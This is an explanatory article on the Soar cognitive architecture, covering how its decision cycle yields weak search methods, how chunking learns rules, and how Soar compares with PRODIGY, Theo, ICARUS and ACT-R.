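Each evaluation takes six decisions, so Soar selects its first move at the 24th decision. With the rule favouring moves that bring a tile home, it selected the same move at the third. The rest of the solution goes like this:

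| Move | Options and scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 down +1, 5 left −1, 7 right −1 | 6 down |
| 2 | 8 down 0, 1 right 0, 4 left −1 | 8 down or 1 right, at random |
| 3, if the 8 moved | 2 right +1, 3 left −1 | 2 right |
| 4 | 1 up is the only move that doesn't undo the last one, so there is no tie | 1 up |
| 5 | 8 left +1, 7 up −1 | 8 left, reaching the goal |

If Soar happens to move the 1 at the second step, the three tiles in the top left corner circulate in the opposite direction, and the solution takes nine moves instead of five.

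At every tie, Soar examines the results of the available moves and takes the one with the highest score. This is *steepest-ascent hill climbing*, which compares all the moves before choosing instead of taking the first that improves the score. One rule scores the board, others make Soar prefer moves with higher scores, and the default rules supply the look-ahead, but the program contains no hill-climbing procedure. The method appears only in the pattern of moves Soar makes as it works on a series of separate subgoals.

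### Getting other methods by adding rules

If Soar can recognise the goal but cannot score other boards, the same machinery produces *depth-first search*. Soar tries 6 down in a subgoal, cannot evaluate the resulting board, and so continues from it. The next moves tie, so Soar enters another selection space and looks ahead one step deeper, and the process repeats.

In a two-player game, Soar needs the additional knowledge that an opponent makes every other move. Suppose it is choosing between moves A and B. The opponent has two replies to A, worth 3 and 9 to Soar, and two replies to B, worth 5 and 6. An opponent who wants Soar to do badly will answer A with the reply worth 3 and B with the reply worth 5, so B is the better move even though A could lead to 9. This way of choosing is called *minimax*.

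One more restriction turns minimax into *alpha-beta* search, which skips lines of play that can't beat a move already examined. If Soar has calculated that move B is worth 5 and then finds a reply that limits move A to 3, it can reject A without examining the opponent's other reply.

These rules do not depend on one another. In depth-limited look-ahead, one rule turns evaluations into preferences and another enforces the limit. If either is removed, Soar still behaves sensibly, though differently. Some methods need no search control. Generate and test, for example, results when a problem space has a single operator that produces candidate solutions and a test that recognises a correct one.

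By 1987 the Soar group had produced about thirty methods in this way, mostly with early versions of the system. Most could work on any task for which the right knowledge was available. A few, including a kind of analogy and a simple kind of planning, worked only on a single task.

Laird and Newell called this organisation a *universal weak method*, because it yields whichever weak method fits the available task knowledge. Soar combines its knowledge as it works, without first choosing a method, whereas programmers ordinarily decide in advance what knowledge is relevant and combine it into a procedure. Combining knowledge during the task is feasible for weak methods because they use little knowledge and are all forms of heuristic search. Soar already provides for proposing and selecting operators, so a new rule only has to link some fact about the task to a preference.

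Soar's designers wrote the rules for trying moves in a subgoal, and a rule that prefers moves with better results is already most of hill climbing. Soar's use of such a method therefore does not show that it can discover a way of solving problems that its designers had left out. Not needing a separate program for each method is still a real advantage, and it lets Soar act on a mixture of knowledge that fits no standard method.

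### What the designer still has to supply

Soar needed seven rules before it could start on even the eight puzzle. One selected the problem space, two described the starting and desired boards, one recognised success, one created the legal moves, and two carried them out. With only these rules, Soar would search without focus until it found a solution.

Besides writing the rules, the designers had to decide how to represent the puzzle. They could have defined 24 operators, covering moves in both directions between each pair of neighbouring cells, or four operators, one for each direction. They instead chose a single general operator for moving a tile into the blank, and Soar made a copy of it for each tile next to the blank. They also supplied the scoring rule, on which the success of hill climbing depends. Newell and colleagues expected Soar to acquire such knowledge from the outside world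 eventually, but for the time being they put it directly into Soar's memory.

In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Bennett and Dietterich objected that this left out the most important part of a theory of methods. Newell had hoped for a theory that would explain how general but inefficient methods become specialised and powerful. They argued that Soar provided a way to merge the rules that define different methods, but that people still had to come up with those rules.

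Bennett and Dietterich instead started with generate and test and moved information from the test into the generator. For instance, a naive program solves x + 3 = 10 by trying one number after another. If it rearranges the equation first, it generates only 7 and has nothing left to test. They derived versions of several weak methods this way, but some of the derivations also needed other kinds of transformation. Their hypothesis that moving information out of the test would be enough had failed, although they still considered it a good foundation.

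The objection is a fair criticism of Soar's account of where methods come from, but it does not undermine the narrower result that one decision procedure can produce many methods when it has the right rules. As Bennett and Dietterich noted, Laird and Newell had conceded that automatic combination must fail once task knowledge becomes complex enough, and had added, "We do not know where such a boundary lies".

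### The decision cycle since 1987

Many later changes allowed Soar to interact with an outside environment, which the 1987 system did not yet do. In Laird's account of the current version, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, each cycle begins with input from perception and ends with output, for instance to a robot's motors. The decision procedure now selects only operators, not problem spaces or states. In 1987 Soar made about one decision a second on a Symbolics 3600, a specialised computer for AI work. It now completes a cycle within the roughly 50 milliseconds that Laird considers necessary for acting in real time.

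Rules can now withdraw what they have added. For example, if a rule proposes that a robot move forward when the way is clear, the proposal disappears as soon as an obstacle comes within range. Changes made by applying an operator remain, because an agent that has counted an object should not lose count when it looks away.

Soar also has numeric preferences, which estimate the future reward from an operator. It adjusts these estimates by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Soar uses them only when the other preferences leave several operators to choose from, and it is then more likely to choose those with higher estimates.

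The list of impasses has also changed. Tie and conflict remain, rejection is no longer a separate kind, and no-change has split in two. One kind of no-change occurs when there is no operator to select, and the other when Soar has selected an operator but can't complete it. The second kind no longer always indicates missing knowledge, because a robot's arm may just need time to move, and the agent then usually waits.

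Subgoals, now usually called *substates*, still end when the impasse does. Suppose a robot building a tower is working out which of several blocks to move, and a person takes away all but one. Only one proposal remains, so the robot selects it and the substate disappears.

The treatment of ties has hardly changed. The official Soar tutorial teaches programmers to evaluate each tied move with a separate operator, whose result is success, failure or a number. The Soar manual still gives look-ahead search as an example of how to compare the candidates.

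## How does chunking turn search into rules, and what did it achieve?

When Soar resolves an impasse, it works out something its rules did not supply directly. In the look-ahead run described earlier, it chose its first move at the 24th decision, but one extra rule would have let it choose at the third. Chunking automatically writes such rules from the results of subgoals, so Soar doesn't reach the same impasse again in similar situations.

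The name "chunking" comes from psychology, where George Miller used "chunk" in 1956 for a symbol that stands for a pattern of other symbols. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) asked whether such a simple mechanism could be the basis for all of a system's learning. Other designers had given their systems several learning mechanisms (Anderson's ACT* had six) or had made them reason deliberately about how to improve themselves. Chunking relies on the problem solver to determine what to learn and when. An impasse shows that some knowledge is missing, the subgoal's result supplies it, and chunking stores it when the subgoal ends.

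### From a result back to its conditions

A new rule needs an action and conditions. The action is the result of the subgoal. The conditions are harder to determine, because they should include all the facts the result depended on and no others.

Soar records every rule firing in the subgoal, with the items the rule matched and added. When the subgoal ends, Soar finds the firing that created the result and looks at the items it matched. Items that existed before the subgoal become conditions of the new rule. If an item arose inside the subgoal, Soar finds the firing that created it and examines that firing in the same way. This *backtracing* continues until only items older than the subgoal remain.

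Suppose working memory contains six facts, A to F, when Soar reaches an impasse. Four rules then fire in the subgoal:

```
A and B  ->  G
C and D  ->  H
E and F  ->  I
H and I  ->  J    (the result)
```

Soar starts from J, which came from H and I. Both arose inside the subgoal, so Soar goes back another step. H came from C and D, and I came from E and F, all of which existed before the subgoal. The chunk is therefore "C and D and E and F imply J". G did not contribute to J, so A and B do not appear in the chunk. The next time C, D, E and F are all present, the chunk adds J during the elaboration phase, before the decision procedure can reach the impasse, so H and I are never created.

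The version of chunking that Laird and colleagues used in 1985 did no such analysis. It made a condition from every older fact that a rule in the subgoal had matched, so it would have included A and B. Searches often follow several wrong paths before finding the right one, and each wrong path could add irrelevant conditions. By the 1987 account, Newell and colleagues had switched to backtracing.

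Soar must also replace the labels in a chunk with variables before the chunk is useful. It gives each object in working memory an arbitrary label, and a new one each time the object is created, so a rule that mentioned the label of a particular board would never fire again. Constants such as "eight puzzle" are left alone. Every occurrence of one label becomes the same variable, and different labels become variables that must match different objects. Requiring different objects is a guess, since the original objects may have been different only by coincidence, but a wrong guess makes the rule too narrow rather than too broad.

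### The eight-puzzle chunk and its effects

In the look-ahead run, the first subgoal to produce a result was the one that gave the move 6 down a score of +1. Newell and colleagues printed the chunk from this subgoal. In plain English, it reads roughly as follows:

> If Soar is evaluating a move in the eight puzzle, and the move would slide a tile into the cell where that tile belongs, then give the move a score of +1.

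To simulate the move, Soar's rules had to find the blank cell, the neighbouring cell and the tile there. The scoring rule then checked that the same tile belonged in the blank cell on the desired board. No rule tested the tile's number, so backtracing never reached it and the chunk does not include the number 6. The chunk also omits the positions of the other tiles, because they had no effect on the score. It therefore applies to the 2 at the third move and the 8 at the fifth, and Soar can score both without look-ahead.

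Soar also learns from the subgoal one level up, which broke the tie by producing a preference for one move over the others. The chunk it learns creates that preference directly from the positions of the tiles. With this chunk, Soar has no tie to resolve in such a position and doesn't need to score the moves.

To measure the effect, Newell and colleagues counted the states Soar examined while solving one eight-puzzle problem under four conditions.

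| Condition | States examined |
|---|---|
| No learning | 20 |
| Learning during the run | 15 |
| Same problem again, after learning | 10 |
| Same problem, after learning only on a different one | 16 |

The drop from 20 to 15 is more informative than the drop to 10, because a program could do well on a repeat of the same problem by remembering its moves. The saving during the first run shows that chunks learned from early positions were already useful in later ones. The figure of 16 is evidence of transfer between problems, since the practice problem had different starting, intermediate and final boards. But these are small counts from a single pair of problems, and they measure search rather than running time.

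Practice also did not improve the heuristic. At the second step of the earlier example, the heuristic gives a good move and a poor one the same score, so a chunk learned from that tie would record the two as equally good. With practice, Soar would choose between them faster, but still at random.

### R1-Soar

The largest early test was R1-Soar, a partial rebuild in Soar of R1, the expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its VAX and PDP-11 computers. R1 had about 3,300 rules and more than 7,000 component descriptions. The first version of R1-Soar covered about 16% of what R1 did, including the hardest part, assigning modules to the backplanes they plug into while allowing for power and cabling.

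Newell and colleagues gave the base version the physical operations of configuring a computer but no advice on which to choose. They then made a second version with two hand-written control rules, and a third with eight more. The table gives the number of decisions each version made on the same small order, with and without chunking.

| Control rules added by hand | No learning | Learning during the run | Rerun after learning | Chunks learned |
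|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

At about one decision a second, the base version without learning took 29 minutes, and the version with ten rules took two and a half minutes. Chunking during the run removed 72% of the base version's decisions, and still removed 40% when the program started with all ten rules. The learning mechanism worked on the new task without changes. This was good evidence that the effects in the eight puzzle were not limited to puzzles.

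However, two rules written by a person saved more than chunking did in its first run, and Soar learned 59 rules where a person needed at most ten. The chunks were narrower than the hand-written rules. The seven decisions on the rerun are also less impressive than they look, because Soar was repeating an identical order. It had built a chunk for every subgoal, including high-level ones whose results were large parts of the finished configuration. Such a chunk is very effective when the same order is repeated but nearly useless otherwise. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987), in *Varieties of Learning in Soar*, a survey of the group's experiments, found little transfer between different tasks in R1-Soar.

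A later version covered about 25% of R1 and had 27 control rules. Newell and colleagues ran it on 15 typical orders with two to fifteen components. This time Soar used *bottom-up chunking*, in which it learns only from subgoals that have no subgoals of their own. These chunks summarise less of the task and are more likely to be useful elsewhere. The program processed the same orders five times, with learning turned on for the second and fourth passes.

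| Pass | Learning | Decisions saved, compared with pass 1 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | – | 314 |
| 2 | On | 14% | 397 |
| 3 | Off | 49% | 397 |
| 4 | On | 49% | 444 |
| 5 | Off | 84% | 444 |

By the last pass, all but four of the orders took the minimum of nine decisions. But the savings of 49% and 84% are averages over orders that Soar had already completed, so they mostly show how well it could reuse its own answers. The 14% saving in the second pass is a better guide to what happens on new work, and Newell and colleagues attributed most of it to repetition within each order. Learning on one order had little effect on the others, and sometimes did harm when a chunk that was too general sent Soar down a wrong path. The fourth pass brought no new transfer of either kind, and Soar only stored more results for use in the fifth.

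Newell and colleagues urged caution about the details. The chunks accumulated from order to order, so the test was not 15 independent experiments. They also blamed some of the weak transfer on their own rules, many of which tested for a particular number when comparing two values would have been enough. A stronger test would have trained Soar on some orders and measured it on others.

Cypress-Soar, a program for designing sorting algorithms, came closer to such a test. Steier and colleagues reported that chunking cut its decisions by almost 70% within one run and by 90–97% when it designed the same algorithm again. Designing a different algorithm after the first took 10–20% fewer decisions, partly because every sorting algorithm in the set must handle a list with one item or none. Once Soar had worked out that such a list needs no sorting, it could reuse the result.

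### Why the representation mattered so much

A chunk can only leave out a detail that the problem solver was able to ignore. How general the chunks turn out to be therefore depends on how the designer has described the task. The clearest demonstration used a method that Richard Korf had developed for puzzles in which progress on one part disturbs another. Suppose a player has the 1 and 2 in place and wants to put the 3 in the top right corner:

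```
1 2 4
3 - 8
7 6 5
```

The player can't do it without moving the 2. Korf solved this by placing the blank first and then one tile at a time, using a *macro-operator* for each step. A macro-operator is a fixed sequence of moves that may disturb the earlier tiles but puts them back by the end. A table of 35 such sequences solves the eight puzzle from any solvable starting position, because the sequence needed at each step depends on where the next tile is but not on where the other unplaced tiles are.

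Soar can learn the same table by learning a control rule for each choice in a sequence, rather than storing the sequence as a unit. Together, these rules make it follow the sequence. Two macro-operators can share some of their rules, which is an advantage over storing whole sequences. Laird and colleagues calculated how many rules the whole table would need with different amounts of sharing.

| Sharing between macro-operators | Rules needed |
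|---|---|
| None | 170 |
| Where two sequences end in the same way | 112 |
| Also where patterns for the same tile are rotations or reflections | 83 |
| Also where such patterns involve different tiles | 61 |

The encoding of the board determines which of these levels Soar reaches. One natural encoding is a grid of nine cells with a tile number in each. Soar then cannot identify the tiles next to the blank without reading their numbers and absolute positions, so both end up in the chunks, and the table takes 112 rules. A better encoding represents tiles, cells and the connections between neighbouring cells as separate objects, and relates each tile's position to its goal cell. Together with a goal test that checks progress step by step, it reduces the table to 61 rules. Soar can now apply what it learned about placing tile 3 to placing tile 5, when the path of the blank is the same except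 for a rotation. Unlike Korf's original table, the 61 rules also work for different goal patterns.

Laird and colleagues ran only the 61-rule version and calculated the other totals by hand. Soar was also too slow to find some of the longer macro-operators, which required searching at least eight moves deep. At each tie, a person had to tell it which move to try first. Soar then checked the suggestion and built the chunk. With this help, Soar produced the whole table from three carefully selected problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that chunks can be very general, but not that Soar could have discovered them alone. The designers also chose the encoding that nearly halved the number of rules.

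Leaving out details had a similar effect in R1-Soar. In one experiment, Soar planned in a simplified problem space, such as one that ignored module widths, and then used the resulting chunks in the full space. Steier and colleagues reported that two simplifications saved 75% of decisions, learning alone saved 60%, and the simplifications and learning together saved 77%. People again had to choose good simplifications, though the group was working on ways to automate this.

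### When chunks are too general

Backtracing produces a correct rule only if it finds everything the result depended on, and sometimes it cannot. Suppose Soar has to find the highest number in a set containing 3, 8 and 5. It keeps the highest number seen so far and returns 8 when it has nothing left to compare. The result depends partly on there being no other numbers, but that fact is not in working memory. The chunk may therefore amount to "if the set contains 3, 8 and 5, then 8 is the highest", which gives the wrong answer for a set that also contains 9.

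Soar could in principle work out why no further rules fired and add those reasons as conditions. Steier and colleagues considered this computationally intractable and noted that the resulting chunk could be less efficient than solving the problem again. The difficulty persists, and *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of Soar's current manual, offers a remedy it calls "a bit of a hack". It tells programmers to mark any rule that relies on having run out of options, so that Soar learns nothing from it.

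Preferences are another source of error. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, explained that backtracing skips rules that only rank the options, on the grounds that a ranking affects how quickly Soar reaches a goal, not whether the result is correct. This assumption often holds, but a designer can easily break it. For example, a route planner might have an operator that reports "no route exists", which the designer has rated worst so that Soar tries it last. The report is correct only because everything else has failed, and the chunk would leave that condition out. Soar can now take such rankings into account, but the option is off by default.

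Errors of this kind are hard for Soar to detect, because a wrong chunk prevents the impasse that would have triggered a search. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) describes a general scheme for recovering from such errors and its use in Robo-Soar, a version connected to a camera and a robot arm. When the arm failed to pick up a triangular block, Robo-Soar recovered and learned to avoid the failure in future.

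Chunking could also make Soar record physical actions that had not happened. If Soar worked out a sequence of six moves in a subgoal and stored the outcome as a chunk, the next time the chunk would immediately put the final board into working memory, although nobody had moved any tiles. Laird and colleagues warned of "illusions about having done something that was not actually done". They avoided these by switching chunking off for the subgoals in which Soar moved the tiles, so that it learned only which moves to choose. In the subtraction program, chunks made Soar write all the digits of the answer at once, and its designers used the same remedy.

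### Explanation-based learning

Other researchers were arriving at much the same method from a different direction. In *explanation-based learning*, a program uses general knowledge to explain a single example and then keeps only the features that the explanation needed. Suppose it has rules for proving that an object is a cup from its flat bottom, its handle and a hollow that opens upwards. When it is given a red cup, its proof doesn't use the colour, so it learns a description that covers cups of every colour. It needs only one example, whereas a program that looks for regularities in data might need many red and blue cups before it discarded colour.

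Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli published a general account of the method in 1986, and Rosenbloom and Laird showed that year that chunking was a variant of it. The rules of a problem space correspond to the general knowledge, the record of rule firings in a subgoal corresponds to the proof, and backtracing picks out the features that mattered. When Rosenbloom and Laird gave Soar several of the examples from Mitchell's paper, it learned nearly identical concepts.

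Explanation-based learning generalised the rules used in the proof, keeping their variables, while chunking worked from the particular values those rules had matched. This difference mattered because a chunk could be more specific than the rules behind it. In subtraction, a rule might require only that the top digit be smaller than the bottom one, but if the digits were 0 and 7, the chunk could require exactly 0 and 7.

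Recent versions of Soar have removed most of this difference. They record why each rule matched as well as what it matched, including its variables and any constraints on them. The Soar manual compares the old and new methods on an arithmetic program. One of the old chunks covered only a column with 0 above 7 where the next two top digits were 0 and 5. Its replacement covers any column where the program must borrow across a zero. The program learned 1,263 chunks with the old method and learns eight with the new one.

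### Faster answers and new knowledge

Chunking and explanation-based learning share a limit. If a program can already prove that an object is a cup, the rule it learns from the proof follows from knowledge it already had. The same is true of the eight-puzzle chunk, because Soar could have found the score by look-ahead at any time. In terms of Newell's knowledge level, chunking brings an agent closer to using everything it knows but does not usually add to that knowledge.

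Faster reasoning matters because an agent with limited time may never reach a conclusion that its knowledge implies. The Logic Theorist, for example, found no proof of Theorem 2.12 without earlier theorems in memory, although those theorems followed from the same axioms. A large enough gain in speed can therefore let a real machine solve problems it could not solve before. But Soar cannot infer the name of the person who set the eight puzzle from the puzzle's rules, and a general intelligence must be able to learn facts like that.

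By 1987 the Soar group had several ways of getting outside knowledge into chunks. In one experiment, Soar solved simple algebraic equations and asked for help when it could not choose an operation. A person could suggest one, which Soar checked before learning from it. In another, Soar read descriptions of the eight puzzle and a river-crossing puzzle in simplified English. It followed the descriptions step by step at first, and the chunks it built were nearly the same as the rules a programmer would have written. Here chunking turned instructions into skill, but something else had to supply and interpret them.

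The subtraction program shows how much can depend on the outside source. In the version that learned its own procedure, Soar had the basic operations, such as borrowing and writing down a digit, but its goal test only checked that every column had an answer. Nothing in the test distinguished a correct answer from a wrong one. Rosenbloom and colleagues therefore advised Soar which operations to try first, so that its first answer would be correct. It learned one or two control rules for each operation, including this one:

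> If Soar is trying to write the difference for a column, and the bottom digit is greater than the top digit, then borrowing into the column is best.

After that, Soar could solve every multi-column subtraction problem with a positive answer. The chunks were far more general than the advice, but without the advice Soar could have learned a wrong procedure just as efficiently.

Storing a plain fact was surprisingly awkward. Suppose Soar is shown the word CAT and must recall it later. If it copies the word in a subgoal, backtracing links the result to the sight of the word. The chunk is then "if you see CAT, produce CAT", which is no help once the word is gone.

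The group's answer was *data chunking*. Soar builds its own version of a word from letters it already has, rather than copying the word it sees. It does this in a problem space where it could build any word, and uses the word it sees only to guide its choice of letters. Because backtracing ignores rules that merely rank options, the word it sees stays out of the conditions, and Soar gets a chunk that can produce CAT later. Data chunking deliberately uses the same omission that makes some chunks overgeneral. Since Soar could always build CAT or any other word, it has to distinguish words it has learned from words it could merely construct. It does so by letting the chunks fire and treating the next impasse as a sign that it has nothing more to recall.

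Many programs do the same job with a single command to store an item. Rosenbloom and colleagues placed this kind of learning at the "unnatural" end of what Soar could do. But they argued in its defence that building a fact from familiar parts is a form of understanding, and that perhaps an intelligent system should have to understand a fact in order to learn it. This argument has some appeal for a scientific theory or a story, but is less persuasive for a telephone number. In their 1989 analysis, they concluded that Soar handled procedural knowledge adequately but that serious questions remained about facts and past events, mainly because all learning had to go through chunking.

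Soar's designers eventually gave up that restriction. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* describes separate memories for facts and for past events, alongside chunking and reinforcement learning. The Soar manual now recommends storing instructions in one of these memories and recalling them inside a subgoal, so that the resulting chunks work without the instructions. This is a simpler solution to the old problem of data chunking, although the programmer still has to make sure that the chunks don't become too general. Chunking is off by default.

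## Which other general agents were built on search, and how did they differ from Soar?

Soar used one decision procedure for every task and, for many years, one way of learning. Other researchers also wanted one program that could handle many kinds of task and improve with experience, but they built it differently. Knoblock (1991), in *PRODIGY*, presented such projects as a move away from studying planning, memory and learning separately, and compared his group's system, PRODIGY, with Soar, Theo and ICARUS. All four search when their stored knowledge runs out. Soar's rival ACT-R also has production rules and goals, but it is not organised around search.

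| System | Where search takes place | What triggers learning | What the designer supplies | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | In a subgoal, when a decision stalls | A subgoal that produces a result | Problem spaces and rules | Puzzles, computer configuration, algorithm design |
| PRODIGY | In a planner that works out a complete solution | Mostly wrong choices and poor plans | Operators and, optionally, control rules | Machining, logistics, robot path planning |
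| Theo-Agent | In a planner that runs when no learned rule applies | Every use of the planner | Goals with priorities, actions, ways of sensing | Finding garbage cans with a mobile robot |
| ICARUS | In means-ends analysis over known skills | A successful means-ends solution | Concepts and initial skills | City driving and other physical tasks |
| ACT-R | Only where a modeller writes rules for it | Rewards, and rules that fire in sequence | Rules, facts and sometimes extra buffers | Models of human behaviour, some practical agents |

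### PRODIGY

Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton conceived PRODIGY at Carnegie Mellon to study how learning improves a planner. The user describes a task as a set of operators, each with preconditions and effects. *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) illustrates this with a drill press that holds one part and one drill bit at a time. To make a hole, the press must first mark the place with a shallow spot, which takes a different bit.

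PRODIGY works backwards from the goal. Only drilling produces a hole, and drilling requires a spot on the part, a twist drill in the machine and the part in the holder. None of these conditions holds at the start, so each becomes a subgoal. Making the spot requires a spot drill in the machine, which is another subgoal. The finished plan has six steps:

1. Put the part in the holder.
2. Put the spot drill in the machine.
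3. Drill the spot.
4. Remove the spot drill.
5. Put a twist drill in the machine.
6. Drill the hole.

While PRODIGY is still working backwards, it can also simulate the plan forwards from the start. Once an operator's preconditions hold, PRODIGY can apply that operator to an internal model of the workshop and continue planning from the new state. The search branches wherever there is a choice, for example between subgoals, between operators that achieve the same subgoal, or between two identical twist drills. Without other guidance, PRODIGY performs a depth-first version of means-ends analysis, which Soar performs only when its rules lead to it.

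PRODIGY's control rules resemble Soar's preferences. A *select* rule restricts the search to certain options, a *reject* rule removes an option, and a *prefer* rule determines which option to try first. For example, one select rule makes PRODIGY use the spot drill already in the machine and ignore any others. If two parts need holes and one is already in the holder, a prefer rule makes PRODIGY drill that one first. PRODIGY applies the select rules, then the reject rules, then the prefer rules. As in Soar, a mistaken rejection can eliminate the only solution.

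Soar and PRODIGY differ most when no rule settles a choice. Soar sets up a subgoal to compare the options. Carbonell, Gil and colleagues (1990), in *Designing an Integrated Architecture*, explained that PRODIGY instead makes a quick, arbitrary choice. If the choice turns out badly and PRODIGY has to backtrack a lot, it tries to learn the missing control rule. They reasoned that a problem solver without knowledge should not try to be clever, and that cleverness should come from learning. A bad guess can waste a great deal of time, but it does no damage outside the program because PRODIGY is only simulating its actions. A good guess avoids the comparison that Soar would have made.

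PRODIGY also had many ways of learning. One module used explanation-based learning to derive control rules from a record of the search, and kept only the rules that saved more time than they took to use. Another, STATIC, derived rules from the description of the operators before PRODIGY attempted any problems. An analogy module reused the reasons behind earlier decisions when a similar problem came up. ALPINE found simplified versions of a task, so that PRODIGY could plan an outline first and add the details later. In Soar, a person had to choose such simplifications.

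Other PRODIGY modules corrected or learned the operators themselves. If an action had an unexpected effect, EXPERIMENT ran tests to correct the operator's description. OBSERVE learned operators by watching an expert, recording the state before and after each action, and then practising. These modules could acquire knowledge that did not follow from what PRODIGY already had. Soar's chunking could do this only with outside information and careful programming.

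HAMLET, a PRODIGY module that learned to produce shorter plans, had a better test than most of the early Soar experiments. Veloso and colleagues trained it on 400 simple delivery problems, each with one or two goals and at most five packages, and it learned 17 control rules. They then tested PRODIGY with and without these rules on 500 new problems, many of them much harder, with a time limit for each.

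| Goals per problem | Problems | Unsolved without rules | Unsolved with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 15 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 44 | 29 |
| 10 | 100 | 68 | 38 |
| 20 | 75 | 62 | 41 |
| 50 | 25 | 24 | 16 |

The number of unsolved problems fell from 218 to 135. With rules that HAMLET had learned from problems with one or two goals, PRODIGY solved nine of the 25 problems with fifty goals, up from one. This is clear evidence that the rules transferred to new and harder problems, although all of them were deliveries. Efficiency improved less. On problems that PRODIGY could solve with or without the rules, they reduced search nodes by 17% and plan length by 6%, and Veloso and colleagues reported no significant drop in running time.

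HAMLET also revised its rules when later problems showed they were too broad or too narrow, whereas Soar had trouble even detecting an overgeneral chunk.

Carbonell and colleagues argued that separate modules were better engineering than Soar's "monolithic structure", but left open which design was closer to the human mind. They wrongly complained that chunking could never be switched off; Soar's designers had switched it off in several experiments. Their broader objection to relying on one learning mechanism was stronger, and Soar's designers later added others. But PRODIGY had trouble combining methods, a problem that Soar's single mechanism avoided. In 1995, Veloso and colleagues acknowledged that they had never had more than two learning modules working together productively.

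### Theo

Tom Mitchell, one of the researchers behind explanation-based learning, led another project at Carnegie Mellon. Mitchell, Allen and colleagues argued in *Theo* that a self-improving system must decide what to learn, when to learn it and which data to use. They argued that it can do this only if it can examine and modify most aspects of its own structure. In Soar, by contrast, learning never changes the architecture.

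Theo stores beliefs in *frames*, records with named slots. When the system needs a slot's value, it infers it from other slots and stores it with an explanation of what it depends on. For instance, a robot may infer from a sonar reading that an object is close, and then that it should back away. If the reading changes, Theo deletes only the beliefs that depended on it and recomputes them when they are next needed.

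Mitchell (1990), in *Becoming Increasingly Reactive*, used Theo to control a Hero 2000 mobile robot that looked for garbage cans in a laboratory. He designed this system, Theo-Agent, so that it "reacts when it can, plans when it must". In each cycle, the robot reads its sensors and chooses an action. It uses a stored choice if one is still valid, then tries its learned rules, and plans only if neither gives an answer. Whenever it plans, it learns a rule for similar situations.

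Mitchell supplied three goals, to approach distant objects, back away from close ones and identify whatever was in front of the robot. He also specified when each goal became active and which took priority. The robot had no rules at first. In one run it detected an object 41.5 inches away and, after some search, planned to move forward ten inches twice. It then learned a rule from this plan and used it to choose the second move without planning. Another of its rules reads roughly as follows in plain English:

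> If the object is unidentified, 15 to 25 inches away and not straight ahead, the forward sonar reading is outside the ranges 3–15 and 25–100 inches, and the battery reading is above 70, then turn to face the object.

The rule contains neither the goal of identifying the object nor the plan to face it and then measure it. The rule includes the sonar ranges because readings inside them would activate one of the other two goals. Explanation-based learning has turned the goal, its priority and the predicted effects of the actions into conditions on what the robot senses. As the robot learns more rules, it explicitly considers its goals less and less often, though its behaviour still serves them.

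Mitchell timed three cycles, from sensing to the start of an action. A cycle in which the robot had to construct a plan took 36.8 seconds. Constructing a very similar plan in the next cycle took 6.4 seconds because many of the necessary beliefs were already in memory. When learned rules made the decision, the cycle took 0.9 seconds. However, the robot needed only five to fifteen rules. Checking r rules took about 80 + 14r milliseconds, so a thousand rules would take about 14 seconds with the same simple method. Mitchell expected larger systems to need better ways of finding the relevant rules.

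Learning made Theo-Agent faster without making its decisions more correct. Its learned rules were only as good as the planner and its model of the robot's actions. To guarantee that a plan to pick up a cup would work, the planner might have to check that nobody had glued the cup to the floor, and the learned rule would then require the same check every time. Mitchell wanted future versions to learn better models from experience and to leave out tests that were rarely worth making.

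### ICARUS

Pat Langley and his colleagues designed ICARUS for agents that act in a physical environment. An early report, *An Integrated Cognitive Architecture for Autonomous Agents*, criticised traditional AI for concentrating on high-level thought and doing little to connect it with the physical world. The design gave the agent knowledge of objects, plans and movements.

Later versions organise knowledge into concepts, which the agent uses to interpret its surroundings, and skills, which it uses to act. Both are hierarchical, so a skill for delivering a parcel by car might include skills for turning and parking. The agent normally carries out a skill by responding to the situation at each moment. Langley and Choi demonstrated this on city driving in *A Unified Cognitive Architecture for Physical Agents*.

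ICARUS used search for unfamiliar problems. *Acquisition of hierarchical reactive skills in a unified cognitive architecture* (2009) describes how ICARUS combines existing skills through means-ends analysis and stores a successful solution as a new skill. If the driver knows how to turn and park but has never made a delivery, it can work back from the delivery to being parked at the address, and from there to being on the right street. The new skill is hierarchical because the solution consists of goals and subgoals. The paper reports experiments with these mechanisms in three domains.

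A Soar chunk supplies a result or a preference for one decision, and a longer course of action takes many chunks firing in turn. An ICARUS skill instead represents an extended activity as a unit that the agent can use within larger activities. This suits physical tasks such as driving, where an agent has to keep responding while it carries out a familiar activity.

### ACT-R

John Anderson built his ACT theories to explain human thought and learning. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, he accepted means-ends analysis as a general description of human cognition, but thought it needed a concept of *strength* to explain why people vary in how they solve a problem and why they improve with practice. He also described his ACT* system there. Numerical quantities like strength are central to how its successor, ACT-R, makes choices.

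*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) sets out the differences in detail. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of *buffers*, small stores that connect rules to perception, movement and long-term memory. ACT-R fires one rule at a time, choosing among competing rules by how well each matches the buffers and by its *utility*, an estimate of how useful the rule is. When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward.

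A student might solve an addition problem by counting or by remembering the answer, with a different rule starting each method. If remembering usually earns a higher reward, the utility of its rule rises and ACT-R chooses it more often. ACT-R doesn't have to simulate both methods and compare their outcomes, which Soar does in look-ahead.

ACT-R can still plan if a modeller writes rules for planning, but its architecture, unlike Soar's, does not begin a search whenever a choice is unclear. Laird considers planning and reasoning about one's own thinking harder to achieve in ACT-R, partly because intermediate results have to pass through long-term memory when the buffers run out. He is not neutral, as one of Soar's creators, but his view follows from design differences that he describes precisely. He also acknowledges that Soar's unlimited working memory makes it less likely to reproduce the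 limits of human short-term memory.

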